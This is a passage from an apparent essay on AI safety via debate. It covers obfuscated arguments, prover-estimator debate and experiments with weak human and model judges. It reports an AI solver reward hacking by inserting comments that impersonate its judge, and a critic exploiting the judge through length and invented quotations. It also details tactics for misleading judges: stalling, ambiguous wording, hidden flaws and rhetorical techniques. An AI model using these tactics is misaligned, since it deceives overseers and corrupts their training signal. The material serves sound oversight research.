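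On other questions, the judge keeps switching between answers. If the answer depends on whether an odd number of conditions hold, each new condition found to hold reverses it. A judge who expects no more such conditions will be sure of one answer, then the other, until the debate stops. A dishonest debater can also stall. If Bob, who is dishonest, says that the ball might be steel and the table magnetic, Alice has to use a turn to show that the ball is glass. In the model, the honest side can need many turns to answer a single objection.

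The laboratory can detect some of these failures without knowing the right answers. It can ask for the judge's opinion after each statement, as Irving and colleagues suggest, and check whether that opinion settles. It can also reverse the speaking order. If skilled debaters leave the judge at 0.3 in one order and 0.9 in the other, Kovařík and Carey's result implies that the debate can go wrong by at least half the difference, or 0.3. Neither check would catch a judge who believes in curving balls, because that judge gives the same verdict throughout the debate and in either order.

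Debate does better in the model when every argument is independent evidence. Each debater then presents their strongest evidence first, and the speaking order makes no difference. Suppose a true claim has ten pieces of evidence for it, each worth 3 to 1, and two against it, each worth 9 to 1. Together they favour the claim by 729 to 1. But after two rounds the judge has seen two pieces from each side and thinks the claim is only 10% likely. The opponent then has no evidence left, so the judge's estimate rises to 50% after four rounds and 90% after six. A short debate can therefore favour the side with a few strong points, even when neither debater says anything false and the judge does the arithmetic correctly.

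Kovařík and Carey leave biased judges to later work, but suggest modelling them as starting with wrong probabilities. In their model, those wrong probabilities do no harm once the debaters have revealed every relevant feature, because the judge has nothing left to guess. But the lay judge of the ball can know the shape of the tube, the speed of the ball and the absence of any sideways push, and still work out the wrong path.

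### When the judge's whole picture is wrong

In the ball example, the judge has to correct only one belief. When the gap in knowledge between the judge and the debaters is wider, the truth may conflict with much of what the judge believes. Many nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. Suppose one of them judges a debate between Alice and Bob, two AI systems that know modern physics. Alice can explain everything in terms of the aether, using ideas the judge has worked with for years. Bob has to overturn those ideas before his answer makes sense. If the judge decides before Bob has finished, training rewards Alice.

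However, Bob can start by pointing to a place where Alice's account fails, such as the 1887 experiment in which Michelson and Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the aether and did not find it. He can then introduce relativity a piece at a time, and the judge only has to find it more plausible than Alice's account. This makes refuting a lie easier than it first appears. But as Bowkis and colleagues recall, physicists needed Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905, as well as the contrary result, before they gave up the aether, so a debate with a fixed number of short statements may end before Bob has explained the new theory.

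### Whether the opponent can expose the error

Defenders of debate rely on each debater to expose the other's tricks, since it is rewarded for doing so. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) states that for this to work, both debaters must be honest when both play their best strategies. This must hold for debaters with realistic computing power, so that training can reach this outcome.

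*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested whether an opponent makes a judge harder to exploit. The researchers trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as a fixed judge. Without an opponent, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. By the time training was 30% complete, it had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge in about 90% of its solutions. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's decisions stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's peak accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.7%, but its accuracy did not decline after the peak.

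The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them. Their rules may be partly responsible, because the critic always gained when the judge rejected a solution and so had a reason to attack correct ones. By contrast, Irving and colleagues let both debaters defend the same answer.

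When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Giving the solver a turn to reply brought accuracy nearly back to its level with the stronger judge. So another round of argument can partly make up for a weak judge, at least in mathematics.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that a critic reliably improved verdicts only if it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could after hearing just the opening case. Even then, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out. Kenton and colleagues encountered this problem when they rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned to recognise correct solutions well, but was slow to learn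 how to convince the judge. People may be easier to correct than weaker AI models, if the finding of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) holds more widely.

In the worst case, the judge learns nothing from the debate. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, this happens when competing debaters have no limit on their abilities. Each debater makes the best case for an assigned answer, whether or not it is true, so the judge may as well ignore them both. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. The halving game avoids it because the judge can check the last step, provided the judge checks it correctly.

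Even a capable debater can forget how to point out lies. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest and lose this skill for lack of practice, so that when one starts lying again, it wins for a while. Training against earlier versions of the debaters sometimes prevents this, but not always. Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by matching solvers and critics from different stages of training, and found no clear sign of them.

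## Physics debates before lay judges, and flaws nobody can find

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debates about physics in which people played every part. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explained the idea in *Writeup* with the example of an employer who hires a physicist and pays according to how good the answers look to a layperson. That employer will get lazy and wrong answers. But if some set of rules made honesty the physicist's best strategy, the same rules might work for training an AI system. If no rules worked on human experts, probably none would work on a machine that knew more physics than any person.

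### Ten minutes, and 90% correct

The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a careful grasp of concepts. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

Two people who understood the physics debated each puzzle. One honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a worse answer using whatever tactics worked. A judge who knew less physics then had at most ten minutes to read the debate and choose an answer. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

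The team set this target after an easier plan failed. At first the debaters wrote free text, up to 350 characters at a time, and workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, judged the transcripts. The team planned to compare these judges with people who had seen no arguments and people who had read a single explanation, right or wrong. But the workers rushed. The team then brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the results were still unreliable. Barnes and colleagues decided to stop looking for small statistical differences and to change the rules until honesty had an advantage that everyone taking part could feel. Their published accounts focus on what went wrong and don't include an overall accuracy to compare with the 90%.

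The team also chose questions that suit debate. It dropped one about the odd behaviour of slinky springs because videos showed what happens but none of the debaters could explain why. It dropped others when someone preparing the dishonest case noticed that the wording allowed a second reasonable answer. A real physics laboratory would have plenty of questions like the ones the team dropped.

### How the dishonest side got away

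Debate relies on the honest debater pressing on a weak point until even a layperson can see it. In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could often avoid this. In one debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The question was probably leading to the case of an air bubble, which is an extreme form of uneven density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, then asked a new question to stall and take control of the debate. Judges struggled to track which points had gone unanswered.

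Barnes told Filan that closer reading would not have been enough. Someone listening to two physicists accuse each other of mistakes cannot tell which accusation to look into. The debaters do know, so she wanted rules that used their knowledge.

Dishonest debaters also gained a lot by choosing the framework. They broke the problem up in a misleading way, then argued within that breakdown using claims that were each true. Honest debaters who spent the whole debate attacking this framework seemed to do worse than those who presented their own case.

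The team therefore replaced free text with structured rounds:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, using two to four claims and no more than 250 characters.
2. Each lists objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters.
3. Each debater accepts or challenges every objection to their own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the only subject of the next round. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which one.
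5. When the rounds run out, or nobody is challenging anything, the judge decides the last narrow dispute. Whoever wins that dispute wins the whole debate.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes further repairs. An honest debater can now use the next round to argue that the claims don't support the conclusion even if they are all true. Debaters also give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is regains those points on reaching it, while a dishonest one who keeps steering towards side issues only loses points.

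Another repair changed how the debaters' probabilities were scored. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. The team instead scored each debater by the logarithm of that probability. Over 100 such cases, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points on the honest one across the 98 where the claim is true and loses about 10.6 across the other two, so exaggerating leaves it with a lower total.

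The judges also changed. To qualify, they had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This gave the team careful readers who did not already know the answers.

### The iceberg, move by move

Splitting an argument into short pieces made it easier to cheat with ambiguous words. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but a dishonest debater claims there are five, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If the opponent disputes the second count, the debater says that "between" includes 5, but if the opponent says that the two ranges overlap, the debater says that it doesn't.

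The same trick worked in the iceberg debates. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, so an iceberg made of 900 grams of ice pushes aside 900 cubic centimetres, whether or not it contains a bubble. When it melts, it becomes 900 cubic centimetres of water, so the water level stays the same.

The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, which makes the tub overflow. Suppose that 700 cubic centimetres of ice and a 200-cubic-centimetre air bubble are underwater at first. Once water has replaced the air, 900 cubic centimetres of ice are underwater. So "the iceberg's displacement" rises from 700 to 900 if it means the ice alone, but stays at 900 if it includes the air.

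The dishonest debater could answer a denial that the displacement increases by saying they had meant the ice, and a denial that the tub overflows by saying they had meant the whole iceberg. The final round covered only one of these objections, so the judge might never see the two meanings side by side. Honest debaters tried to explain the switch within their character limit, but this did not work reliably.

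The team's answer was cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of each debater at the moment they make a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know which objection the debate went on to pursue, so it can't tailor its answer. Barnes and colleagues work through how the iceberg debate would then go:

1. The dishonest debater argues that the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the tub overflows.
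2. The honest debater asks the saved copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the ice and air below the waterline, or only the ice.
3. If the copy usually answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflowing. More ice is underwater, but it has taken the place of the air, so the total has not changed.
4. If the copy usually answers "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower. The air doesn't sink, because it escapes.
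5. If the copy changes its answer from one time to the next, the honest debater shows the judge two contradictory replies. If it keeps avoiding the question, the honest debater rephrases the question and then quotes the evasion.

The judge reads only the quotations that a debater chooses to show, so the questioning takes up little of the ten minutes.

The team could not save a copy of a human debater, as is easy with an AI model, so it used clumsier substitutes. In one version, a debater who got a surprising answer could return to the original statement and replay the debate from there, which required some good faith on both sides. In another, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the question.

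In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle even harder problems than those in PSPACE, with arguments that would take exponentially many steps to write out. But it works by showing the honest debater which of two claims the opponent can't defend, which assumes the honest debater can recognise the false one.

### A wrong argument with no visible mistake

Barnes also played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that, without friction, both must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, so the pressure should differ between the pipes, and the pipe with the higher pressure should squirt farther. She was fairly sure that this second argument was wrong, but she could not say which step was wrong.

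Barnes and Christiano came to see this as a general weakness. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which a few steps are flawed, but neither debater knows which ones. Either debater may know for other reasons that the conclusion is false, but this does not help the honest debater decide which step to object to.

Suppose Alice gives an argument of 1,000 steps, and five of them are flawed. Bob knows that she is wrong but has to pick a step at random. He hits a flaw with probability

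5 / 1,000 = 0.5%

In the other 99.5% of debates, the judge examines a sound step, rightly approves it and declares Alice the winner. The judge has made no mistakes about physics, so remedies for judges' errors, such as training them better or pooling their votes, don't help. In the halving game, Bob could always choose the half with the false step because he had run the simulation himself, but here he can't tell where the false step is.

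The judge might try to be suspicious of long arguments. But an honest argument can also run to 1,000 steps, and to the judge it looks almost the same. Suppose the judge starts out thinking that the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain five flaws. A randomly chosen step then turns out to be correct. A sound argument always passes this check and the flawed one passes it 99.5% of the time, so the judge should now be

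1 / (1 + 0.995) = 50.1%

sure that the argument is sound. If the judge accepts arguments that pass one check, liars nearly always win. If the judge rejects them, a dishonest debater can defeat any long and honest argument by announcing that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

Checking more steps raises the judge's chance of finding a flaw only slowly. The judge would need to check about 130 of the 1,000 steps for an even chance of finding at least one of the five flaws. A 95% chance would require checking about 450, and by then the debate saves little over reading the whole argument.

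Barnes and Christiano conclude that random checking is enough for two kinds of argument. The first is short enough for the debaters to search completely. The second is robust, meaning that its conclusion survives unless many steps are wrong. If a false conclusion needed 300 bad steps out of 1,000, each random check would have a 30% chance of finding a bad step.

### How to hide a flaw from yourself

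It is easy to build an obfuscated argument in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim *F*. She picks some statement *A* that neither debater can settle, with about an even chance of being true, and makes two claims:

- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Alice's first claim is wrong if *A* is false, and her second is wrong if *A* is true. She then supports each claim with two more, built in the same way from another unsettled statement. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 small claims. Exactly one is false, and she has no better idea than Bob which one.

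A dishonest debater can also hide an error in a total by dividing it among many regions. Suppose a photograph shows a cloud of particles, and the debaters can count the particles exactly in small regions but can only estimate the number in larger ones. Alice overstates the total by 16. She adds 8 to her estimate for each half of the photograph, 4 for each quarter, and so on. After ten halvings, the 16 extra particles are divided among 1,024 regions, so her count for a region picked at random is probably correct.

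Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number that is the product of two very large primes. Alice claims it is prime. She says it has no prime factor below some value *X*, and none above it. Bob can show with a quick test that the number is not prime, but to say which of these two claims is false he would have to find a factor, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge. If Bob's proof had a mistake, Alice could find it much more easily than Bob could find a factor, so the judge can learn much more from her failure than from his.

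In physics, they could see no such clue. As far as they could tell, someone could write obfuscated arguments for every puzzle they had studied, including the iceberg and a question about a ball on a string. Honest arguments were also hard to judge. The team wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 separate claims. Among these claims, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely to be true. If 30 independent claims each have a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 29%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

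Experts often know things without having an argument that a layperson could follow, which is part of the difficulty. After solving hundreds of problems, a physicist may sense that an approach is bad. Barnes told Filan that an obfuscated argument about mechanics might look fishy to her, because arguments about energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. A lay judge of the oxygen molecule question is in the same position.

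The evidence for this is thin. Barnes admitted to Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can win this way. They wrote several of these arguments, reviewed them and judged that a person could get good at making them with practice. They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. An AI debater might be better than a person at finding or hiding them.

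### Paying for doubt instead of discovery

Alice could avoid the problem by writing out the complete argument, as in the "doubly-efficient" debate of 2023, but this rules out checking arguments too long to write down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debate and changes what Bob has to do.

In their version, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. A debate goes like this:

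1. Alice gives an answer. Bob says how likely it is to be right, and Alice earns a small reward that is larger the more he agrees with her.
2. Alice breaks her case into a few supporting claims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true, including how their mistakes might go together.
3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. She breaks that claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates those. If his new estimates imply a different probability from his old one, in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference and he loses it. If they differ in the other direction, she loses it and he gains.
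5. This continues until the claim is small enough for a person to judge. The person's answer then takes the place of Bob's estimates in the final comparison.

For example, Bob gives a claim a 60% chance and Alice says this is too low. She breaks the claim into parts, and his estimates for the parts imply 90%, so she gains 0.3 before any weighting for the round.

Bob never has to say where the flaw is. Go back to the argument with five flaws in 1,000 steps, and imagine that Alice presents it all in one round. Bob says that each step has a 99.5% chance of being right, but that five of them are wrong, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Alice can point to any step and say that 99.5% is too low. If the step is sound, she gains 0.005, and if it is flawed, she loses 0.995. She doesn't know where the flaws are, so on average she gains

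0.995 × 0.005 − 0.005 × 0.995 = 0

Saying "too high" does no better. Under the older rules, a flaw that nobody could find counted in favour of the person who made the argument, but here it counts against her. Her only remaining reward is for her opening answer, and it is larger when Bob thinks she is right, so she does best by giving true answers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to someone reviewing a computer program. Finding the exact bug is hard, but a reviewer can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If the programmer can't supply enough tests to remove the doubt, the reviewer doesn't have to approve the program.

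For this to work, Alice must not be able to tell Bob's probabilities from the truth. The proof shows that such a Bob exists and needs only moderately more computing power than Alice if she makes few claims per round. One factor in the computing power required is 2 to the power of three times the number of claims. This factor is 512 with three claims per round and about a billion with ten.

The proof builds Bob by correcting his estimates whenever Alice could spot an error in them. Nobody could carry out this procedure, since each correction requires knowing the right answers. The proof shows that a good enough estimator is possible, but one would still have to be found through training.

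### Arguments that can survive a little doubt

Bob can also use his doubts dishonestly. Suppose Alice's 1,000 steps are all correct and her conclusion depends on every one. Bob declares the conclusion false, claiming that exactly one step is wrong but that he can't say which. He then gives each step a 99.9% chance of being correct, which is only 0.1 percentage points too low, so Alice can gain very little by disputing any of them.

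Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success to an honest prover only if the argument is stable. Let *ε* be the largest chance that any one of the supporting claims is wrong. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, however the mistakes are combined,

P(the conclusion comes out wrong) ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

A small *ρ* means that slight doubts about the claims can cause only slight doubt about the conclusion. In the example with 1,000 necessary steps, *ε* is 0.001 and the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so *ρ* has to be 1,000. The conclusion backed by two thirds of published papers is much sturdier, because Bob has to overturn a quarter of the supporting papers to undo the majority. Even if he won't say which ones are wrong, he has to give each of them a 25% chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is only 4. Alice can easily dispute an estimate that is off by 25 percentage points.

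The value of *ρ* also determines how much training the method needs. Suppose each claim rests on ten others and the argument is three levels deep. If Bob picked claims at random under the older rules, catching a single flaw would take about 10³, or 1,000, debates. With *ρ* = 4, prover-estimator debate needs roughly 4³, or 64, up to a constant factor. This reduction doesn't occur in the halving game. Each stretch of the simulation is correct only if both of its halves are, so *ρ* is 2, and ten halvings give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is about the number of steps in the simulation.

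If an argument is not stable, an honest prover may lose, but a dishonest one still gains nothing on average. So the rules tend to reject good arguments rather than accept bad ones. This is the safer mistake, but the physics laboratory could lose many correct answers, because a long derivation usually fails if any line in it is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that stable arguments will be common where people draw conclusions from many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in experimental science. Alice needs only one stable argument for her case, even if many others are unstable.

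She also has to know whether every smaller claim she raises is true. A physicist who knows the answer by intuition but can't defend the steps of any argument for it gets no guarantee.

### Criticism and a first test

The original proof contained a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues first defined stability by how likely each claim is given the answers to others. Their July 2026 revision corrects the definition to use each claim's overall probability. Three of the six authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found the error and repaired the theorem.

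Barnes was not convinced that the method solves the problem she had described. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), she praised the technical work but did not think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into smaller ones. She also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" a little misleading. This seems fair, since the honest prover needs a stable argument and must know every claim in it. A large part of her original worry was about experts who have only their intuition to go on.

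The first experimental results are discouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, a 2026 paper from Harvard, Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about long texts. The questions had known answers, so they could check who was right. They matched the rewards to the theory, but the training still failed, and they argue that larger models alone would not fix it. In their view, the guarantee describes the game's outcome when both sides play well, and ordinary training does not reliably teach language models to play that well.

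The theory allows for such a failure because it assumes that Alice settles on a strategy and Bob then finds a nearly perfect reply. In real training both players keep changing, so Bob may always be responding to a strategy Alice has already changed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several times for each change to Alice. A single experiment on reading questions can't show whether better training would make the method work, or how the method would do on physics.

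Even a perfectly trained estimator would not protect the laboratory from a judge with a misconception. In the final round, a person still decides a small claim, and their answer determines who gains points. If Alice says that the ball keeps curving and the person agrees, she wins points from Bob, who honestly gave that claim a low probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to future work, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

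## What experiments show about weak judges

The "Thinking Physics" debates produced no overall figure for how often lay judges sided with the truth. Other teams have since measured this, mostly on subjects other than physics. In their experiments, the debater defending the true answer often had an advantage with a weak judge, but usually a small one, and on some hard questions the debater defending a false answer did better. The results vary partly because the teams tested different kinds of weakness and compared debate with different alternatives. Most teams used debaters that had never been trained against the judge.

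### Missing evidence and missing skill

A judge can be weak because they have not seen the evidence or because they cannot evaluate it. The early experiments mostly studied the first problem. They gave judges hard questions about long texts, taken from a collection called QuALITY, and limited the judges' access to the texts.

Parrish and colleagues (2022) found no benefit from debate in *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, and their second experiment, with two turns, did no better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) hid the text from the judge and used skilled human debaters. Debate worked better than consultancy, the usual comparison. In standard consultancy, researchers assign a single expert an answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with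 More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also got good results with language models as debaters. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as one would expect if persuasive skill helps debaters defend true answers more than false ones.

A debater in these experiments could win by showing the judge a key line from the text, just as one real pixel could settle the hidden-photograph game. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate helped less when judges could see the text, which suggests that some of the gains came from finding evidence rather than checking it better. The lay judge in the ball-and-tube example already has all the relevant facts, so debate would have to help in some other way.

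Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested language-model judges that could see the whole problem but lacked skill, in subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that debate could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. A judge has little to learn from debaters who are no more able than it is, but may not be able to follow debaters who are far more able. Debate may therefore work best when the gap in ability is moderate, though nobody has measured how large it can be before debate stops helping.

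### Judges who start with a false belief

The experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) are closer to the case of the judge of the ball, because about half of the judges began with a false belief. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will probably also think that American policy on them in the 1970s covered only exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market.

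Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two claims in three turns of at most 100 words. They had no information about what the judge believed. The non-expert judges chose a claim before and after the debate. In all, 507 people took part in five versions of the experiment.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, accuracy stayed roughly the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The judges who saw debates started 10 points lower, so part of the difference between the two methods may come from their having more room to improve. Another group read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first claim before the debate, but this difference could be due to chance.

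These results suggest that debate can move a judge who starts out wrong. But 57.6% is a weak signal, since a coin toss would give 50%. The mistaken belief was also easier to correct than a theory of motion, because the judge only had to learn that a supersonic airliner existed. Someone who expects the ball to curve has to give up an idea that seems to explain what they see every day. The researchers say their questions were hard because of unfamiliar facts and did not require long chains of reasoning.

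Judges who felt surer were right more often. In two of the versions combined, 61.3% of judges were right after the debate. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, but they were little more than a quarter of the judges. If the ratings are read as probabilities, even these judges were overconfident. A laboratory could still use confidence to decide which verdicts to trust more, as long as it did not take the ratings literally.

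The results for model judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. When judges had no planted belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and accuracy for Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. When the researchers instructed judges to hold a false belief about the topic, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%.

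The larger models probably had most of the facts already, so debate could add little. Being instructed to hold a belief is also different from actually holding it. Each model was instructed to answer from an assigned point of view but to change that view if the arguments were strong enough, so a model that kept its view may only have been following the first instruction.

Model judges matter even to a laboratory that hires human judges, because its reward predictor would judge most of the training games. If people can correct themselves during a debate but the predictor can't, most training games will lack that correction. A predictor trained on human verdicts might do better than the general-purpose models in this experiment, which had no such training.

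### How far presentation moves people

The debaters in that experiment argued more or less plainly. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, an October 2026 study from Brown University, measured what happens when one debater uses rhetorical tricks. In debates about four short detective stories with known culprits, one language model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers most often suspected. Each had three turns, in which it set out the facts, made its accusation and then answered the other side, and neither could invent evidence.

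In most of the debates, one side also used one of four techniques: anchoring (fixing an early impression in the judge's mind), logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon, or extra length. The side using the technique was sometimes the one accusing the real culprit and sometimes the other, so the researchers could separate the effect of the technique from the effect of the truth. Each of 369 people read one debate, without having read the story, and chose which suspect they thought was guilty. They earned a bonus if they were right.

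On average, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This figure is half the difference between how often judges chose a side when it used a technique and how often they chose it when its opponent did. A side that would otherwise win half the time would win about 59% of the time if it used a technique and 41% if its opponent did.

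The estimates for single techniques were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant alone, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The longer speeches contained an extra reason for the accusation, so some judges may have responded to that reason rather than to the length.

An effect of 8.6 points could matter a lot in training. If an honest argument would otherwise persuade 55% of judges, and only the dishonest debater uses such techniques, that share falls to about 46% and training then favours the false answer. The effects may cancel out if both debaters learn the techniques, but the study can't show this because only one side used a technique in any debate.

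The researchers also selected the debates before any person saw them. Six language models judged each debate with and without the technique. The researchers kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the side using the technique and none moved away, and they regenerated the rest. Because of this selection, ordinary rhetoric of the same kind would probably have a smaller effect. But training also selects for whatever moves the judge, over far more attempts and with feedback from the actual judge, so trained debaters might have a larger effect. The language models in the study used the techniques because the researchers told them to, and nobody knows how often debaters would learn them unprompted.

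The study offers little evidence that arguing for the truth helped much. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. About half the judges saw each order, so they were right roughly 52% of the time overall. The researchers had made the task hard by choosing the most suspicious innocent person as the alternative suspect.

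The gap between 63% and 41% may be an effect of speaking order, as the researchers interpret it, or one pair of stories may have been easier than the other. The same side spoke first in every version of a given story, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and four stories are too few to tell which explanation is right.

About 30% of the judges correctly identified which side had used a technique. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, which suggests that noticing a technique weakens it. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some judges may have accused a side of bias because they had just decided against it. Judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave an explanation, but the judges who focused on evidence may have been more careful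 readers to begin with.

### When trusting the AI scores higher

How good a debate result looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose that judges are right 70% of the time after a debate. In consultancy with assigned answers, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believes everything it says scores 50%, which is 20 points worse than debate. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to argue for. If it chooses correctly 75% of the time, the same judge scores 75%, which is 5 points better than debate.

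In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave each of 106 freelance workers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and argument, and knew that these answers were usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also got a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

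GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, so they would have done as well by copying GPT-4's answers without doing any research. After their research, they were also more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it. But a non-expert in surgery may not recognize a contradiction, so failing to find one in 20 minutes is weak evidence that the answer is right.

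Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot scored higher than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). This is consistent with a simple strategy of giving your own answer when you know it and otherwise trusting the chatbot. That strategy can raise the score without catching any of the chatbot's mistakes on questions the person could not have answered alone, and it stops helping once the chatbot knows everything the person knows.

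A preliminary experiment came closer to a full debate. Of 192 people who discussed difficult questions with GPT-3.5, half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. The extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), adds that seeing both arguments improved accuracy on the questions where the model was wrong, which are the ones a laboratory needs a judge for.

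Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked whether the two AIs should be opponents in the first place. They collected 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one of them was right. In their debates, each model defended its first answer for five turns. In the alternative, disagreement resolution, the two models looked for the point on which their disagreement turned, and either could adopt the other's answer. The main judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Their average accuracy was:

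| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who do not interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the stronger consultant's answer | 64.6% |

Judges were much more accurate after a debate than when answering alone. But one of the two debaters was always right, so picking between their answers at random would have given 50%. Accuracy also varied widely with the questions. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini was right after 64% of debates with one pair of debaters and 69% with the other. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were 35% and 33%.

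Jiang and colleagues explain the advantage of disagreement resolution with a formula. Let *q* be the judge's chance of picking the right answer when the two models still disagree at the end. Then, approximately,

P(judge is right) = P(both settle on the truth) + P(they still disagree) × *q*

In a debate with fixed positions, the two models never reach agreement, so the judge's overall accuracy equals *q*, its accuracy when they disagree. For a judge that can't tell the answers apart, *q* is ½. In disagreement resolution, the models agreed by the end at least 96% of the time, so *q* had little effect on overall accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases.

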